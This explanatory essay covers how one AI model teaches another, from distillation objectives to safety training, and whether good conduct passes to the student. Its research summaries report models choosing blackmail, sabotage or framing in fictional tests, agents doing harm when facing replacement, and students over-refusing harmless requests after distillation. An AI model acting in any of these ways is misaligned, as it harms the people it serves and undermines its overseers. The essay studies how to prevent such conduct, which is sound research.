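# What makes one AI model a good teacher of aligned behaviour to another

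## How does one model teach another, and what counts as success?

A language model writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and these probabilities are called its token distribution. Training adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine those probabilities. People used to supply most of the material for the later stages of training by writing sample answers or choosing the better of two, but other models now do much of this work. The model that supplies the training signal is the teacher, and the model whose weights change is the student.

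In *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015), Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained a small network to match the output probabilities of a larger one and called the procedure distillation. Bai and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic extended teaching between models to conduct in *Constitutional AI* (2022), where a model replaced human judges in assessing answers to harmful requests against a set of written principles. By 2026 teaching of this kind was routine. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, cites published reports on Qwen3, MiMo, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 that all describe it. The teacher need not be larger than the student. It may be a specialist in one field, an earlier version of the student, or the student itself with extra information in its prompt.

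The literature also often uses the terms "policy" and "rollout". A model's policy determines how probable each possible answer to a given prompt is. A rollout is one complete answer drawn from that policy.

### Four channels

Suppose a user missed yesterday's blood-pressure tablet and asks whether to take two today. A good answer will advise against it, because a double dose can be dangerous. A teacher can influence how the student answers through written examples, token probabilities, scores or preferences, and written criticism.

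With written examples, the teacher answers the user itself. It advises against doubling the dose, explains when to take the next tablet and suggests calling a pharmacist. Training then raises the probability that the student gives to each token of that answer. This is called off-policy training because the student's own policy didn't produce the text. *On-Policy Distillation*, by the AI company Thinking Machines, compares it to watching a chess grandmaster play excellent moves from positions a novice rarely reaches. A careful teacher never opens its answer with "Yes, take both", so its examples don't show how to recover from such an opening. If the student does begin that way, it has no example to follow, and one error can lead to another.

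A teacher's token probabilities contain more information than its text alone. *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (Fang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a picture labelled "cat", to which a teacher assigns 0.72 for cat, 0.20 for fox, 0.06 for dog and 0.02 for rabbit. These probabilities show that the cat looks rather like a fox, which the label does not. A teacher can supply such probabilities for its own text or for the student's. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answer and the teacher scores every token. If the student starts with "Yes" and the teacher gives that token a low probability, training makes the student less likely to write it.

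Thinking Machines gives an example in which a student model treats a puzzle about ice cubes in a frying pan as plain arithmetic, without accounting for melting. The teacher penalises most heavily the tokens where the reasoning starts to go wrong. The wrong final answer receives almost no penalty because it follows predictably from the text before it. In the tablet case, the "Yes" would probably receive most of the penalty, and the dosing instructions after it very little.

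Scores and preferences apply to the whole answer. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) obtained them in two ways. In one, a teacher compared two answers, and its preferences trained a reward model, a separate model that scores answers. In the other, the teacher rated each answer directly from 1 to 10, and the reward was the average of the ten possible ratings, weighted by the probability the teacher gave each. Human raters found 88% of replies harmless from the student trained with the reward model, against 76% for a student that learned from human preferences and 64% for the model before either kind of training.

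A teacher may also work from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) describes the reward as the weighted sum of the scores on each criterion. For example, a rubric for medication advice might give 5 points for a warning against doubling the dose, 3 for correct advice about the next tablet and 2 for a friendly tone. An answer that omits only the warning still earns 5 out of 10. Whoever sets the weights decides how many points that omission loses. Even if the weights are well chosen, the student cannot tell from the total which part of the answer went wrong.

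Written criticism can tell a student model what is wrong with its answer, for example that it permits a double dose and never mentions a pharmacist. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes such criticism as richer than a score and says it takes less effort to provide than a full demonstration. But criticism in a prompt doesn't change the model's weights, so developers need a way to turn it into training. In *Constitutional AI*, the model revised its answer in response to the criticism and then trained on the revision. Song and colleagues likewise used the improved second attempt to train the student's response to the original question, without the criticism attached, because users don't usually supply a critique and wait for a second draft. When the researchers instead rewarded the whole conversation, second attempts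 improved but first attempts hardly did.

*The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that students may learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong. For example, if a teacher wrongly criticised a student's warning as alarmist, the student could learn to leave such warnings out.

### The objectives behind the channels

Inside the model, every possible next token first receives a raw score, $z$. The model converts scores into probabilities with the formula

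$$p(k)=\frac{\exp(z_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

where $\tau$ is the temperature. Suppose the answer has reached "You should" and the candidates are "call" (a pharmacist), "wait" (for the next dose) and "take" (both tablets), with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At temperature 1 the probabilities are about 67%, 24% and 9%. At temperature 2 they are about 51%, 31% and 19%. A higher temperature flattens the distribution, which makes the teacher's lesser preferences easier for the student to learn from.

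To compare teacher and student, researchers mostly use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they separate:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_k P(k)\log\frac{P(k)}{Q(k)}$$

The classical distillation loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, adds a teacher term to a data term. Fang and colleagues write it as

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{data}}+\lambda\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p_{\text{teacher}}\,\|\,p_{\text{student}})$$

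The data term is large when the student gives a low probability to the known correct answer. The weight $\lambda$ sets how strongly the teacher's distribution influences training. Both terms are available for a labelled photograph. The tablet question has many acceptable answers and no official one, so the data term often drops out. The teacher's distribution is then the only target, and nothing offsets any fault in it.

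KL divergence is not symmetric, and its direction affects what the student learns. Forward KL averages over the tokens that the teacher finds likely. As *Entropy-Aware On-Policy Distillation of Language Models* (2026) explains, it penalises the student for neglecting anything the teacher might have written. Reverse KL averages over the tokens that the student finds likely, and penalises the student for writing what the teacher would not. An invented case with two imperfect students shows the difference:

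| Token after "You should" | Teacher | Narrow student | Broad student |
|---|---|---|---|
| "call" | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.35 |
| "wait" | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.35 |
| "take" | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Forward KL from teacher | 0 | 1.57 | 0.31 |
| Reverse KL from teacher | 0 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The broad student is much closer to the teacher by forward KL, even though three times in ten it starts an answer that leads towards a double dose. The narrow student is closer by reverse KL, even though it almost never gives one of the teacher's two good answers. The choice between the two measures matters when a student can't match the teacher exactly, as a small student usually can't, because an exact match would score zero on both.

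Developers commonly pair forward KL with teacher text and reverse KL with student text. The forward pairing trains the student to cover everything the teacher might do in the teacher's situations. The reverse pairing trains the student to avoid, in its own situations, what the teacher would avoid. Piskorz, Berthon and van der Schaar (2026), in *On-Policy or Off-Policy Learning?*, point out that either form of KL can be used with either model's text, and they tested all four combinations on medical, scientific and arithmetic questions. Average accuracy with forward KL stayed between 71% and 73% whichever model wrote the text. With reverse KL it ranged from 35% to 72%, depending heavily on the learning rate, the size of each training step. These tests measured skill, so they do not settle which combination is better for the tablet question.

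Scores enter training through reinforcement learning, whose objective fits on one line:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,y)\big]$$

The goal of training is to find the policy $\pi$ whose answers $y$ to prompts $x$ earn the highest average reward $R$. When the teacher scores the answers, $R$ is the teacher's assessment of them. The scores of the student's likely answers must also vary (this spread is called the reward variance), because equal scores don't show the student which answers to favour.

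### Four ways to measure the result

The simplest measure is gain, the student's score after teaching minus its score before. In the Thinking Machines experiments, a student with eight billion parameters (weights) rose from 60% to 70% on AIME'24, a set of competition maths problems, after about 150 steps of on-policy distillation. A stricter version compares the student with a copy that trained on the same tasks without a teacher. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty, 2025) makes this comparison for mathematics and reports an improvement of 10.4% for a model with half a billion parameters but only 0.2% for one with seven billion. Gain therefore depends a good deal on how much room the student had to improve.

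Gap recovery corrects for that room. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, defined it for the unusual case of a weak teacher and a stronger student:

$$\text{gap recovered}=\frac{\text{student}-\text{weak teacher}}{\text{ceiling}-\text{weak teacher}}$$

The ceiling is the score of the same strong model after training on correct answers. If the teacher scores 60, the student 72 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered 12 points of the 20-point gap between the teacher and the ceiling, or 60%. A student that only matches its teacher recovers 0%, and one that does worse has a negative result. When the teacher is the stronger model, the equivalent measure is the student's gain divided by the original gap between student and teacher.

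Fidelity measures how closely the student reproduces the teacher, right or wrong. In *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021) measured it in two ways: the share of cases in which both models have the same top answer, and the average KL divergence between them. They also caution against reading agreement as evidence of teaching, because accurate models tend to agree even when neither taught the other. If three independently trained models score 55%, 75% and 95%, the weakest and the strongest can agree on at most 60% of cases, while the middle one and the strongest must agree on at least 70%. To separate the effect of teaching from that of accuracy, Stanton and colleagues trained another student on an unrelated teacher and checked whether that student agreed with the original teacher just as often.

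The remaining measure is how the student behaves in situations that training did not cover, which can reverse conclusions drawn from familiar tasks. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that the strong student did worse than its weak teacher on 11 of 19 kinds of corrupted photographs. Piskorz and colleagues found no consistent advantage from student-written text on familiar tasks, but a clear one on harder versions of an arithmetic puzzle.

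Consider a teacher that answers 90 of 100 questions correctly, and two invented students:

| Measure | Smaller student | Larger student |
|---|---|---|
| Correct before teaching | 50 | 80 |
| Correct after teaching | 75 | 88 |
| Gain | 25 | 8 |
| Share of gap to teacher recovered | 63% | 80% |
| Same answer as the teacher | 83 | 80 |
| Correct on 100 unfamiliar questions | 48 | 61 |

The smaller student gained more and matches the teacher more closely, partly because it repeats nine of the teacher's ten mistakes. The larger student repeats only one of them, closed a larger share of its gap, and handles unfamiliar questions better. Which student was taught better depends on which of these results matters most to the person asking.

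Real experiments show the same conflict. Stanton and colleagues trained an image classifier to imitate a teacher of the same design. As they added training images, the student agreed with its teacher more often but became less accurate, because it had been outperforming the teacher and was now imitating it more closely. With a stronger teacher made of three networks, agreement and accuracy both rose, though accuracy rose only slightly. Ramesh and colleagues found no statistically significant relation between how well student language models solved mathematics problems and how often they agreed with the teacher.

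### Skill, conduct and the candidate properties

All of these measures can assess either skill, meaning success at tasks such as mathematics, or conduct, meaning whether a model is honest, refuses when it should and avoids harm. A student model may know the pharmacology of blood-pressure tablets perfectly and still give a user unsafe advice to take two.

Tang and Yen (2026), in *Imprinting*, show that two students can be almost equally skilled yet behave very differently. They made two teachers from one model, one more willing than the other to accept harm to people, with almost equal scores on a general knowledge test. Both teachers wrote correct answers to the same ordinary science questions, and a smaller model was trained on each set of answers. On unseen questions, the harm-accepting teacher's student scored 58% and the harm-avoiding teacher's student 56%, so the harm-accepting teacher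 looks slightly better on accuracy alone. The researchers also gave the students scenarios in which an agent must choose between its business goal and avoiding a stated risk to people. The harm-accepting teacher's student avoided the harm in 31% of cases, compared with 59% for the other student.

Most experiments on teaching measure only accuracy. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) notes that evaluations of distillation check whether the student keeps the teacher's abilities on tasks, but not whether it also picks up the teacher's safety behaviour. Evidence about what makes a good teacher is therefore mostly evidence about passing on skills, and applying it to conduct requires a separate argument each time.

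Five properties of the teacher might predict a good result. Competence is how well the teacher does the thing it teaches, although a student can learn less from a much stronger teacher than from a moderately stronger one (the capacity gap). Closeness is how similar the teacher's way of working is to the student's. *Rethinking On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* finds that on-policy distillation needs a teacher that has compatible patterns of thinking and something new to offer. Calibration is how closely the teacher's probabilities match how often it is right, and Fang and colleagues argue that a slightly less accurate but better calibrated teacher may be more useful. Consistency is giving the same judgement to cases that are alike in every relevant way. Models don't always do this. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), repeated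 scores from Claude Opus 4.1 on a single grading task had a standard deviation of 4 to 5 points out of 100. Skill at teaching is the ability to choose the example, explanation or criticism that a particular student can use, which a model might lack even if it does the task well.

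## Does good conduct pass to the student as well as skill does?

Good conduct can pass from teacher to student, but less dependably than skill. Developers have used model-written text to train students that refuse harmful requests and resist temptation, and some of those students behaved better than their teachers did by default. Other students became more skilled but also easier to talk into causing harm. How well a student behaves seems to depend more on what the examples contain than on how well the teacher behaves without instructions.

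### Teaching from written principles

Anthropic's researchers trained the teacher in *Constitutional AI* to be helpful but not to avoid harm, and when a user wanted to hack into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app. They then had it criticise and revise its own answers, using one of 16 written principles, chosen at random, in each round. They collected four revisions for each of about 183,000 prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, and trained a fresh model on these together with ordinary helpful answers. Crowdworkers who talked to both models judged the student more harmless than its teacher. The student was still more harmful than a model trained on human judgements of harm, but further training on AI preferences made it less harmful than that model.

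The teacher's criticisms were often inaccurate or overstated, and large models' revisions were about as harmless without them. The teacher needed to be able to write a harmless answer when asked, and it could, even though its default conduct was poor. However, the crowdworkers' conversations resembled the training prompts, so the experiment mainly tested conduct in familiar situations. Too much of the later training also made students harsh towards users or led them to pad their answers with stock comforting phrases.

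In *Constitutional AI*, the student trains on answers produced using the principles, but not on the principles themselves. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes a method that teaches the rules as well. The researchers started with a reasoning model, which writes out a chain of thought before answering, and trained it for helpfulness without any safety data. They put the relevant safety rules in its prompt, collected its reasoning and answers, and filtered them with a reward model that was also given the rules. They then deleted the rules from the prompts and trained the model on the results. The teacher and student were therefore the same model, and the teacher's only advantage was having the rules in its prompt.

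In one example, a user disguised a request for untraceable payment methods with a letter-substitution code. OpenAI's o1 model decoded the request, recalled the rule against helping with illicit behaviour and refused. OpenAI reports that the method generalises strongly to safety situations outside the training data, and that o1 was better than GPT-4o at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. But o1 is also a better reasoner than GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the teaching.

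*Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025) used a separate teacher, GLM 4.5 Air, to give three smaller models a character. The teacher answered questions in character, following a constitution of about ten first-person statements in its prompt. The students answered the same questions without the constitution and were trained to prefer the teacher's answers to their own. Each student then wrote 10,000 reflections on its new character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on those. The researchers did this for 11 characters, including a sarcastic one, one devoted to human flourishing and a deliberately malicious one.

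The researchers tested whether students kept their intended character when the original, untrained model had written the first reply in a conversation. The student wrote the next reply, and a classifier tried to identify the student's intended character. The classifier's F1 score, which has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.66 to 0.84 for students that had learned only from the teacher, and from 0.86 to 0.95 for students that had also trained on their own reflections. The second group had more training and different material, so either could explain the higher scores.

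These tests mostly measured manner, and sounding candid evidently doesn't guarantee getting the facts right. The flourishing character is supposed to tell hard truths, but after learning it, Qwen 2.5 7B fell from 54.7% to 47.9% on TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods. The Llama student lost three points on TruthfulQA, and the Gemma student hardly changed. Qwen's score on a commonsense reasoning test rose from 59.5% to 70.2%.

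### Demonstrations that include reasons

*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a teacher's explanations add to its examples. The researchers put Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model, in fictional situations where it could pursue its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime, and it did so in 22% of cases. They then had Claude write about 10,000 transcripts of an assistant resisting similar temptations. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate only to 15%.

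The researchers then had Claude write the examples under new instructions to think carefully about its role, be open about uncertainty and avoid deception. They removed these instructions before training. The assistant in the new transcripts still declined, but was more likely to explain its ethical reasons. Training on these transcripts reduced the rate to about 3%, and the researchers found similar results with datasets of equal size. This is unusually direct evidence for the value of explanations, because both sets of examples showed the right action.

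The best training material, in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the assistant gave advice, looked quite different from the tests. Three million tokens of it worked as well as 85 million tokens of the near-copies of the test. The crucial step was having Claude rewrite each piece of advice with the relevant part of its constitution in view. When the researchers skipped that step, the misalignment rate was 19%, compared with about 1% when they included it.

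The advice also improved conduct on a broader automated assessment. By contrast, Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on near-copies of the tests. Its blackmail rate was close to zero, but it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from that training, which a developer testing only for blackmail would have missed.

The reasons given for a behaviour can also determine what a student learns from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two copies of a model on documents that explained the same cheese preferences, attributing them to a belief in affordability for one copy and to pro-American values for the other. They then trained both copies on identical examples, such as preferring cream cheese to Brie. Afterwards, the first copy favoured cheaper items in areas such as art and transport, while the second endorsed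 more pro-American positions on politics and culture.

The same approach reduced harmful actions by AI agents in tests where they faced replacement. For Qwen2.5-32B, the rate fell from 68% to 5%, compared with 48% for a version trained only on examples with reasoning, as in deliberative alignment. For Qwen3-32B, it fell from 54% to 7%, compared with 14% for the version trained only on examples, although that version caught up when trained on many more of them. Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the rules. After training on bare rules, Qwen2.5-32B misused its safety policies to justify harm in 20% of cases. More detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explanations of the values behind the rules reduced it to 2%.

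A small share of contrary examples can override such lessons. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, invented a shipping business in which a model could either follow a charter or maximise profit. One model read 190 million tokens of documents about the charter and then trained on 8,192 examples in which both motives led to the same choice. When the motives later conflicted, it followed the charter 90% of the time. The researchers then replaced 164 of the examples, or 2%, with ones that favoured profit, and the figure fell to 13%. The two versions described and endorsed the charter about equally in conversation, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the difference.

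Two of the charter's seven clauses appeared in the documents but never in the later examples. GLM-4.5-Air followed those clauses 53% of the time, compared with 19% for a model that had not read the documents. For a Gemma model with 27 billion parameters, the figures were 37% and 26%. The gain shrank when the researchers replaced demonstrations in the documents with descriptions, so part of it depended on the demonstrations. A shipping charter is only a stand-in for ethical principles, but the results suggest that a teacher's explanations work best alongside examples that consistently agree with them.

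### Why truthfulness and ethics can slip

Developers often distil a model simply to make it more capable, without addressing its conduct. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) finds that distillation on harmless tasks improved students' task performance but made students that already refused harmful requests more likely to comply with them. The template used to format the training prompts could make this worse.

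Distillation can worsen some kinds of conduct while improving others. *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026) compares a student distilled from a reasoning teacher with an ordinary instruction-following counterpart. The distilled student produced stereotypes in 10.5% of cases on harmless prompts, against 4.9% for the counterpart, and refused 32% of harmless moral questions, against 0.5%. But it protected private information better. In one test that tried to extract such information, the student leaked it in 50% of cases and the counterpart in 97%.

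*Repairing the Trustworthiness of Distilled Language Models* (Shubham, Vyas and colleagues, 2026) offers two reasons why truthfulness and ethics might decline while task scores hold up. The first is that few training examples may show the relevant behaviour. If only five of 10,000 examples concern missed medicines, a student can match its teacher very well on average and still learn little about the teacher's caution with medicines. The second is that a small student can't reproduce everything its teacher does, and training favours the patterns that appear most often.

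The researchers propose these causes but do not test them. Their experiments test a way to repair students after distillation, using pairs of good and bad answers. For example, one pair gives San Francisco and China as the origin of fortune cookies, with San Francisco as the truthful answer. The repair changes the student's weights, $\theta$, approximately as follows:

$$\theta_{\text{repaired}}\approx\theta-\beta\,(G+\lambda I)^{-1}\nabla L$$

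The loss $L$ falls as the student learns to prefer the good answers, and $\nabla L$ is its gradient. The matrix $G$ measures how strongly changes to the weights affect the student's predictions on other text, so its inverse limits the changes that would disturb those predictions most. The numbers $\beta$ and $\lambda$ control the size and stability of the step.

The repair improved the ethics measure by 5% to 9% and the truthfulness measure by 2% to 6%. Perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts text, rose by at most 1.6%. These results are consistent with the original training having too few relevant examples, but extra examples might have helped even if the problem had another cause. A direct test of coverage would be to distil two copies of the same student from the same teacher, with more ethical questions in one of the training sets.

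The evidence on student size is mixed. Before repair, the perplexity of the GPT-2 students fell steadily from 26.5 to 16.5 as their size rose from 120 million to 760 million parameters. Their truthfulness scores, where lower is better, were 6.55, 5.71 and 6.29 in order of size, so the largest student did worse than the middle one. Among the Qwen students, truthfulness improved slightly with each increase in size. Shubham and colleagues give no scores for the teachers, so it is unclear how much truthfulness, if any, each student lost in distillation.

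### Does a safer teacher give a safer student?

A teacher's own safety record is a weak guide to how safe its students will be. *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026) describes students trained on refusals by OpenAI's o1-mini. Jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, succeeded against this teacher only 3.1% of the time, yet its students became less safe. The paper hypothesises that the students may have magnified the teacher's small flaws, or copied its refusals without learning why a request was harmful.

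Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, compared seven teachers and six students. Each teacher received safety rules and wrote reasoning and answers for a common set of prompts. A separate safety model removed harmful answers, and the students trained on the rest. The larger teachers had given fewer harmful answers, but the students' safety did not consistently increase with their teachers' size or safety. Skill depended more clearly on the teacher. The general ability of a 14-billion-parameter student fell by 48% to 57% after it learned from a 1.5-billion-parameter teacher.

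To find out where the remaining unsafe answers came from, the researchers compared each student with itself before training. In the example they show, the two versions' token probabilities were closer on unsafe answers than on safe ones, as measured by KL divergence. The unsafe answers therefore seemed to be left over from before training. The students were also inconsistent. When asked the same question eight times, they often gave mostly safe answers but some unsafe ones.

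Pathmanathan and Huang used this to choose among the eight answers, picking the one whose internal representation least resembled the original model's. This cut the success rate of attacks by 28% to 35% on three benchmarks, with some loss of accuracy on ordinary questions. If old habits are the main problem, even a perfectly safe teacher may not remove them all. The teaching was still worthwhile. In one test with repeated, adaptive attacks, the success rate against a Qwen student fell from 68% to 18%.

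A teacher can also give safe answers but reason in ways that are bad for a student to learn. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) identifies five risky patterns in the reasoning that students copy. Sometimes the reasoning never recognises that a request is harmful, or it includes dangerous details. Mild wavering over whether to help can also make the student less safe. It is harder for safety classifiers to catch because it isn't harmful in itself, and it wouldn't show up in a count of the teacher's harmful answers.

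The student may also learn to look as if it is deliberating without fully doing so. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) finds that in one model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the decision to refuse depended heavily on the opening sentence of its reasoning, while in GPT-OSS-20B it developed more gradually. The paper suggests that distillation may explain this difference, but the two models differ in other ways too.

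Bad conduct doesn't always pass to the student either. The teacher in *SafeSteer* (2026) refused nearly all of 805 harmless requests. Students trained from it by on-policy distillation learned its safety behaviour but kept answering harmless requests.

### Who should write the safety examples?

Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *ThinkSafe*, had student models write their own safety examples. For each harmful prompt, the researchers told a frozen copy of the student that the request was harmful and instructed it to refuse. The copy answered harmless prompts without this instruction. A separate safety model, Llama-Guard-3, rejected unsafe answers, and the student trained on the rest without seeing the instruction.

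The argument for this approach is that it changes the student as little as possible. Let $p$ be the student's original distribution over answers, $\alpha$ the probability that one of its answers passes the safety filter, and $p^{+}$ the distribution of its answers that pass. For any distribution $r$ of acceptable training answers,

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p)=-\log\alpha+D_{\mathrm{KL}}(r\,\|\,p^{+})$$

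If 40% of the student's answers pass, the first term is about 0.92 no matter who writes the examples. The second term is zero only if the examples follow the student's own distribution of acceptable answers, so an outside teacher usually adds to the distance. The instruction to refuse also adds some distance. Staying close to the original student protects the trained student's existing abilities but doesn't by itself make it safe.

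Lee and colleagues compared their method with datasets from outside teachers. SafeChain contains reasoning and answers by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. *STAR-1* (2025) describes a dataset of 1,000 examples, selected from those a larger teacher wrote with detailed safety policies in its prompt. The table gives each student's combined safety score, which is the average of its rate of harmful answers on three tests and its rate of refusals on harmless prompts. Lower scores are better.

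| Student | Before | Own examples | SafeChain | STAR-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 48.2 | 29.7 | 45.3 | 41.9 |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 35.3 | 17.4 | 37.6 | 25.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 22.6 | 5.1 | 31.6 | 20.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 19.6 | 4.5 | 29.4 | 15.4 |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 50.2 | 42.2 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| R1-Distill-7B | 43.7 | 29.5 | 38.0 | 38.0 |
| R1-Distill-8B | 39.1 | 19.1 | 33.7 | 13.6 |

Self-written examples gave the best result for six of the seven students. The seventh was safer with STAR-1, but its average reasoning score was 64.5%, against 67.6% with its own examples. SafeChain improved the four students that started with scores of 39 or worse and harmed the three that started with better scores. Examples may pull a student towards the standard of conduct they show, which would harm a student that already exceeds it.

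The reasoning in the examples also mattered. Removing it from the refusals made R1-Distill-7B less safe, raising its score from 29.5 to 44.4. The smallest Qwen3 student became slightly safer without the reasoning, but worse at solving problems.

An outside teacher can still be the better choice for safety. The researchers swapped the self-written examples of two similarly sized students, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B. The R1 student's safety score improved by 14.3 points with Qwen's examples and by 8.0 with its own. Qwen3-1.7B had been the safer of the two beforehand, so in this case a safer teacher produced a safer student. But both students reasoned less well after the swap, and Qwen3-1.7B lost 22.6 points. Lee and colleagues also acknowledge that self-teaching requires a student that can already recognise harm, and a model without earlier safety training may not be able to.

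### Separating the teacher from the teaching

*ThinkSafe* and SafeChain differ in more than who wrote the examples, because only the *ThinkSafe* teacher was explicitly instructed to refuse. The table therefore doesn't prove that students are their own best teachers. The researchers also tried self-written examples without that instruction, using SafeChain's rule of keeping a prompt only if all five answers were safe. A prompt that the student handles safely half the time has a 3% chance of being kept, compared with 77% for one it handles safely 95% of the time. The training set therefore consisted largely of cases the student already handled well.

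With these examples, Qwen3-8B scored 21.3, compared with 29.4 for SafeChain and 4.5 for the full *ThinkSafe* method. So for this student, changing the author accounted for about 8 points and adding the instruction for about 17. The comparison with STAR-1 is harder to interpret because the author, prompts, number of examples and training settings all differ.

Llama-Guard-3 filtered the *ThinkSafe* examples and decided which of the student's later answers were harmful. Pathmanathan and Huang also used one safety model for both jobs. In both studies, students may partly have learned what the safety model accepts, including any mistakes it makes.

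Pathmanathan and Huang gave every teacher the same prompts, but their teachers differed in size, family and style of reasoning as well as in safety. Their results can therefore show that safer teachers don't reliably produce safer students, but can't isolate the effect of the teacher's safety. The comparison in *Teaching Claude Why* is better controlled because the same model wrote examples with and without fuller ethical reasoning, though it can't show whether another teacher would have done better.

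To isolate the effect of the teacher's conduct, an experiment would need two equally skilled versions of one teacher that behaved differently and taught the same student from the same prompts. Tang and Yen's imprinting experiment comes close, but its teachers were answering science questions and had no instructions to teach conduct.

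## Does a stronger teacher produce a better student?

A stronger teacher usually produces a better student if it is only moderately ahead of the student. Beyond some point, improving the teacher adds little and can even make the student worse, a problem called the capacity gap. The most capable model available may therefore be the wrong teacher, and a developer might have to train students with several candidates to find the right one. The main experiments on the gap measure skills such as recognising pictures, predicting text and solving puzzles, rather than conduct.

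### Early evidence from image classifiers

Researchers described the gap in image classifiers before they looked for it in large language models. Cho and Hariharan (2019), in *On the Efficacy of Knowledge Distillation*, took one small student, a network called ResNet18 with about 12 million weights, and gave it teachers of increasing size. They tested it on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs:

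| Teacher | None | ResNet18 | ResNet34 | ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student's error | 30.24% | 30.57% | 30.79% | 30.95% |
| Teacher's own error | – | 30.24% | 26.70% | 23.85% |

Each improvement in the teacher made the student slightly worse, and the student did best with no teacher. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of much smaller images, distillation helped, but the student's accuracy rose and then fell with larger teachers.

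Either the student copied its large teachers and this didn't help, or it couldn't copy them. To find out which, Cho and Hariharan measured how often student and teacher disagreed on CIFAR-10 test images. For one student, disagreement rose from 4.05% with the smallest of four teachers to 4.81% with the largest, which suggests that the larger teachers were harder to copy.

A small network can represent only some of the ways of dividing pictures into categories, and a large teacher may have learned one that the student can only approximate. In classical distillation the student is also trained to fit the correct labels, and with so few weights it may get closer to the teacher only by fitting the labels less well. When Cho and Hariharan switched off the teacher's part of the loss before the end of training, the ResNet34 teacher's student matched the labels better and the teacher worse. Its error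 fell to 29.16%, lower than that of a student trained without a teacher. But the larger teachers still produced the weaker students.

Stopping the teacher's training early helped too. A ResNet50 teacher stopped after 35 passes through the training images had an error of 27.01%, about three points worse than the fully trained version. Yet its student had an error of 29.05%, compared with 29.35% for the fully trained teacher's student. *Distillation ≈ Early Stopping?* (2019) reports a similar pattern on another set of images, where a teacher trained for 80 passes taught better than versions trained for 40, 120, 160 or 200.

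### Teacher assistants

If the gap between teacher and student is too wide for one distillation step, a developer might use two. In *Improved Knowledge Distillation via Teacher Assistant*, Mirzadeh, Farajtabar and colleagues (2019) distilled a large teacher into a medium-sized "teacher assistant", then distilled that into the small student. They describe three effects of making a teacher larger. It predicts better, which helps the student. It also becomes harder to imitate, and its probabilities concentrate more on one answer, so they give the student less information about the alternatives. The first effect outweighs the other two only while the teacher is small.

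An assistant is less accurate than the teacher but easier for the student to imitate. In one test, the student had two convolutional layers (the layers that detect visual patterns) and the teacher had ten. The student scored 70.2% on its own, 72.6% when taught directly by the teacher, and 73.5% with an assistant in between. The best assistant had four layers. Six layers would be the midpoint in size, but four came closer to the midpoint in accuracy, so accuracy was a better guide than size to the gap between two networks.

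Across five comparisons, using an assistant raised accuracy by 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points over ordinary distillation. Cho and Hariharan tried the same idea and found no benefit. Their student's average error was 8.03% when it learned directly from a large teacher, 7.99% when it learned through a medium-sized one, and 7.68% when the medium-sized network was the only teacher. Mirzadeh and colleagues searched for good training settings over 120 trials in each experiment, while Cho and Hariharan mostly used standard settings, which may explain the difference. In either case, an assistant recovers only a little of the accuracy lost to the gap between teacher and student.

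### Where a better teacher stops helping

Image classifiers choose from a short list of categories, while a language model assigns probabilities to many thousands of tokens. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) looked for a formula to predict how well a language model learns from a given teacher. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. They trained the students on ordinary web text to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token, with no separate reward for predicting the actual text.

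The researchers measured each model by its loss on unseen text, which is lower when the model gives higher probabilities to the tokens that actually come next. Their formula for the student's loss is

$$L_S=L_T+\frac{1}{L_T^{c_0}}\left(1+\left(\frac{L_T}{\tilde L_S\,d_1}\right)^{1/f_1}\right)^{-c_1 f_1}\left(\frac{A}{N_S^{\alpha}}+\frac{B}{D_S^{\beta}}\right)^{\gamma}$$

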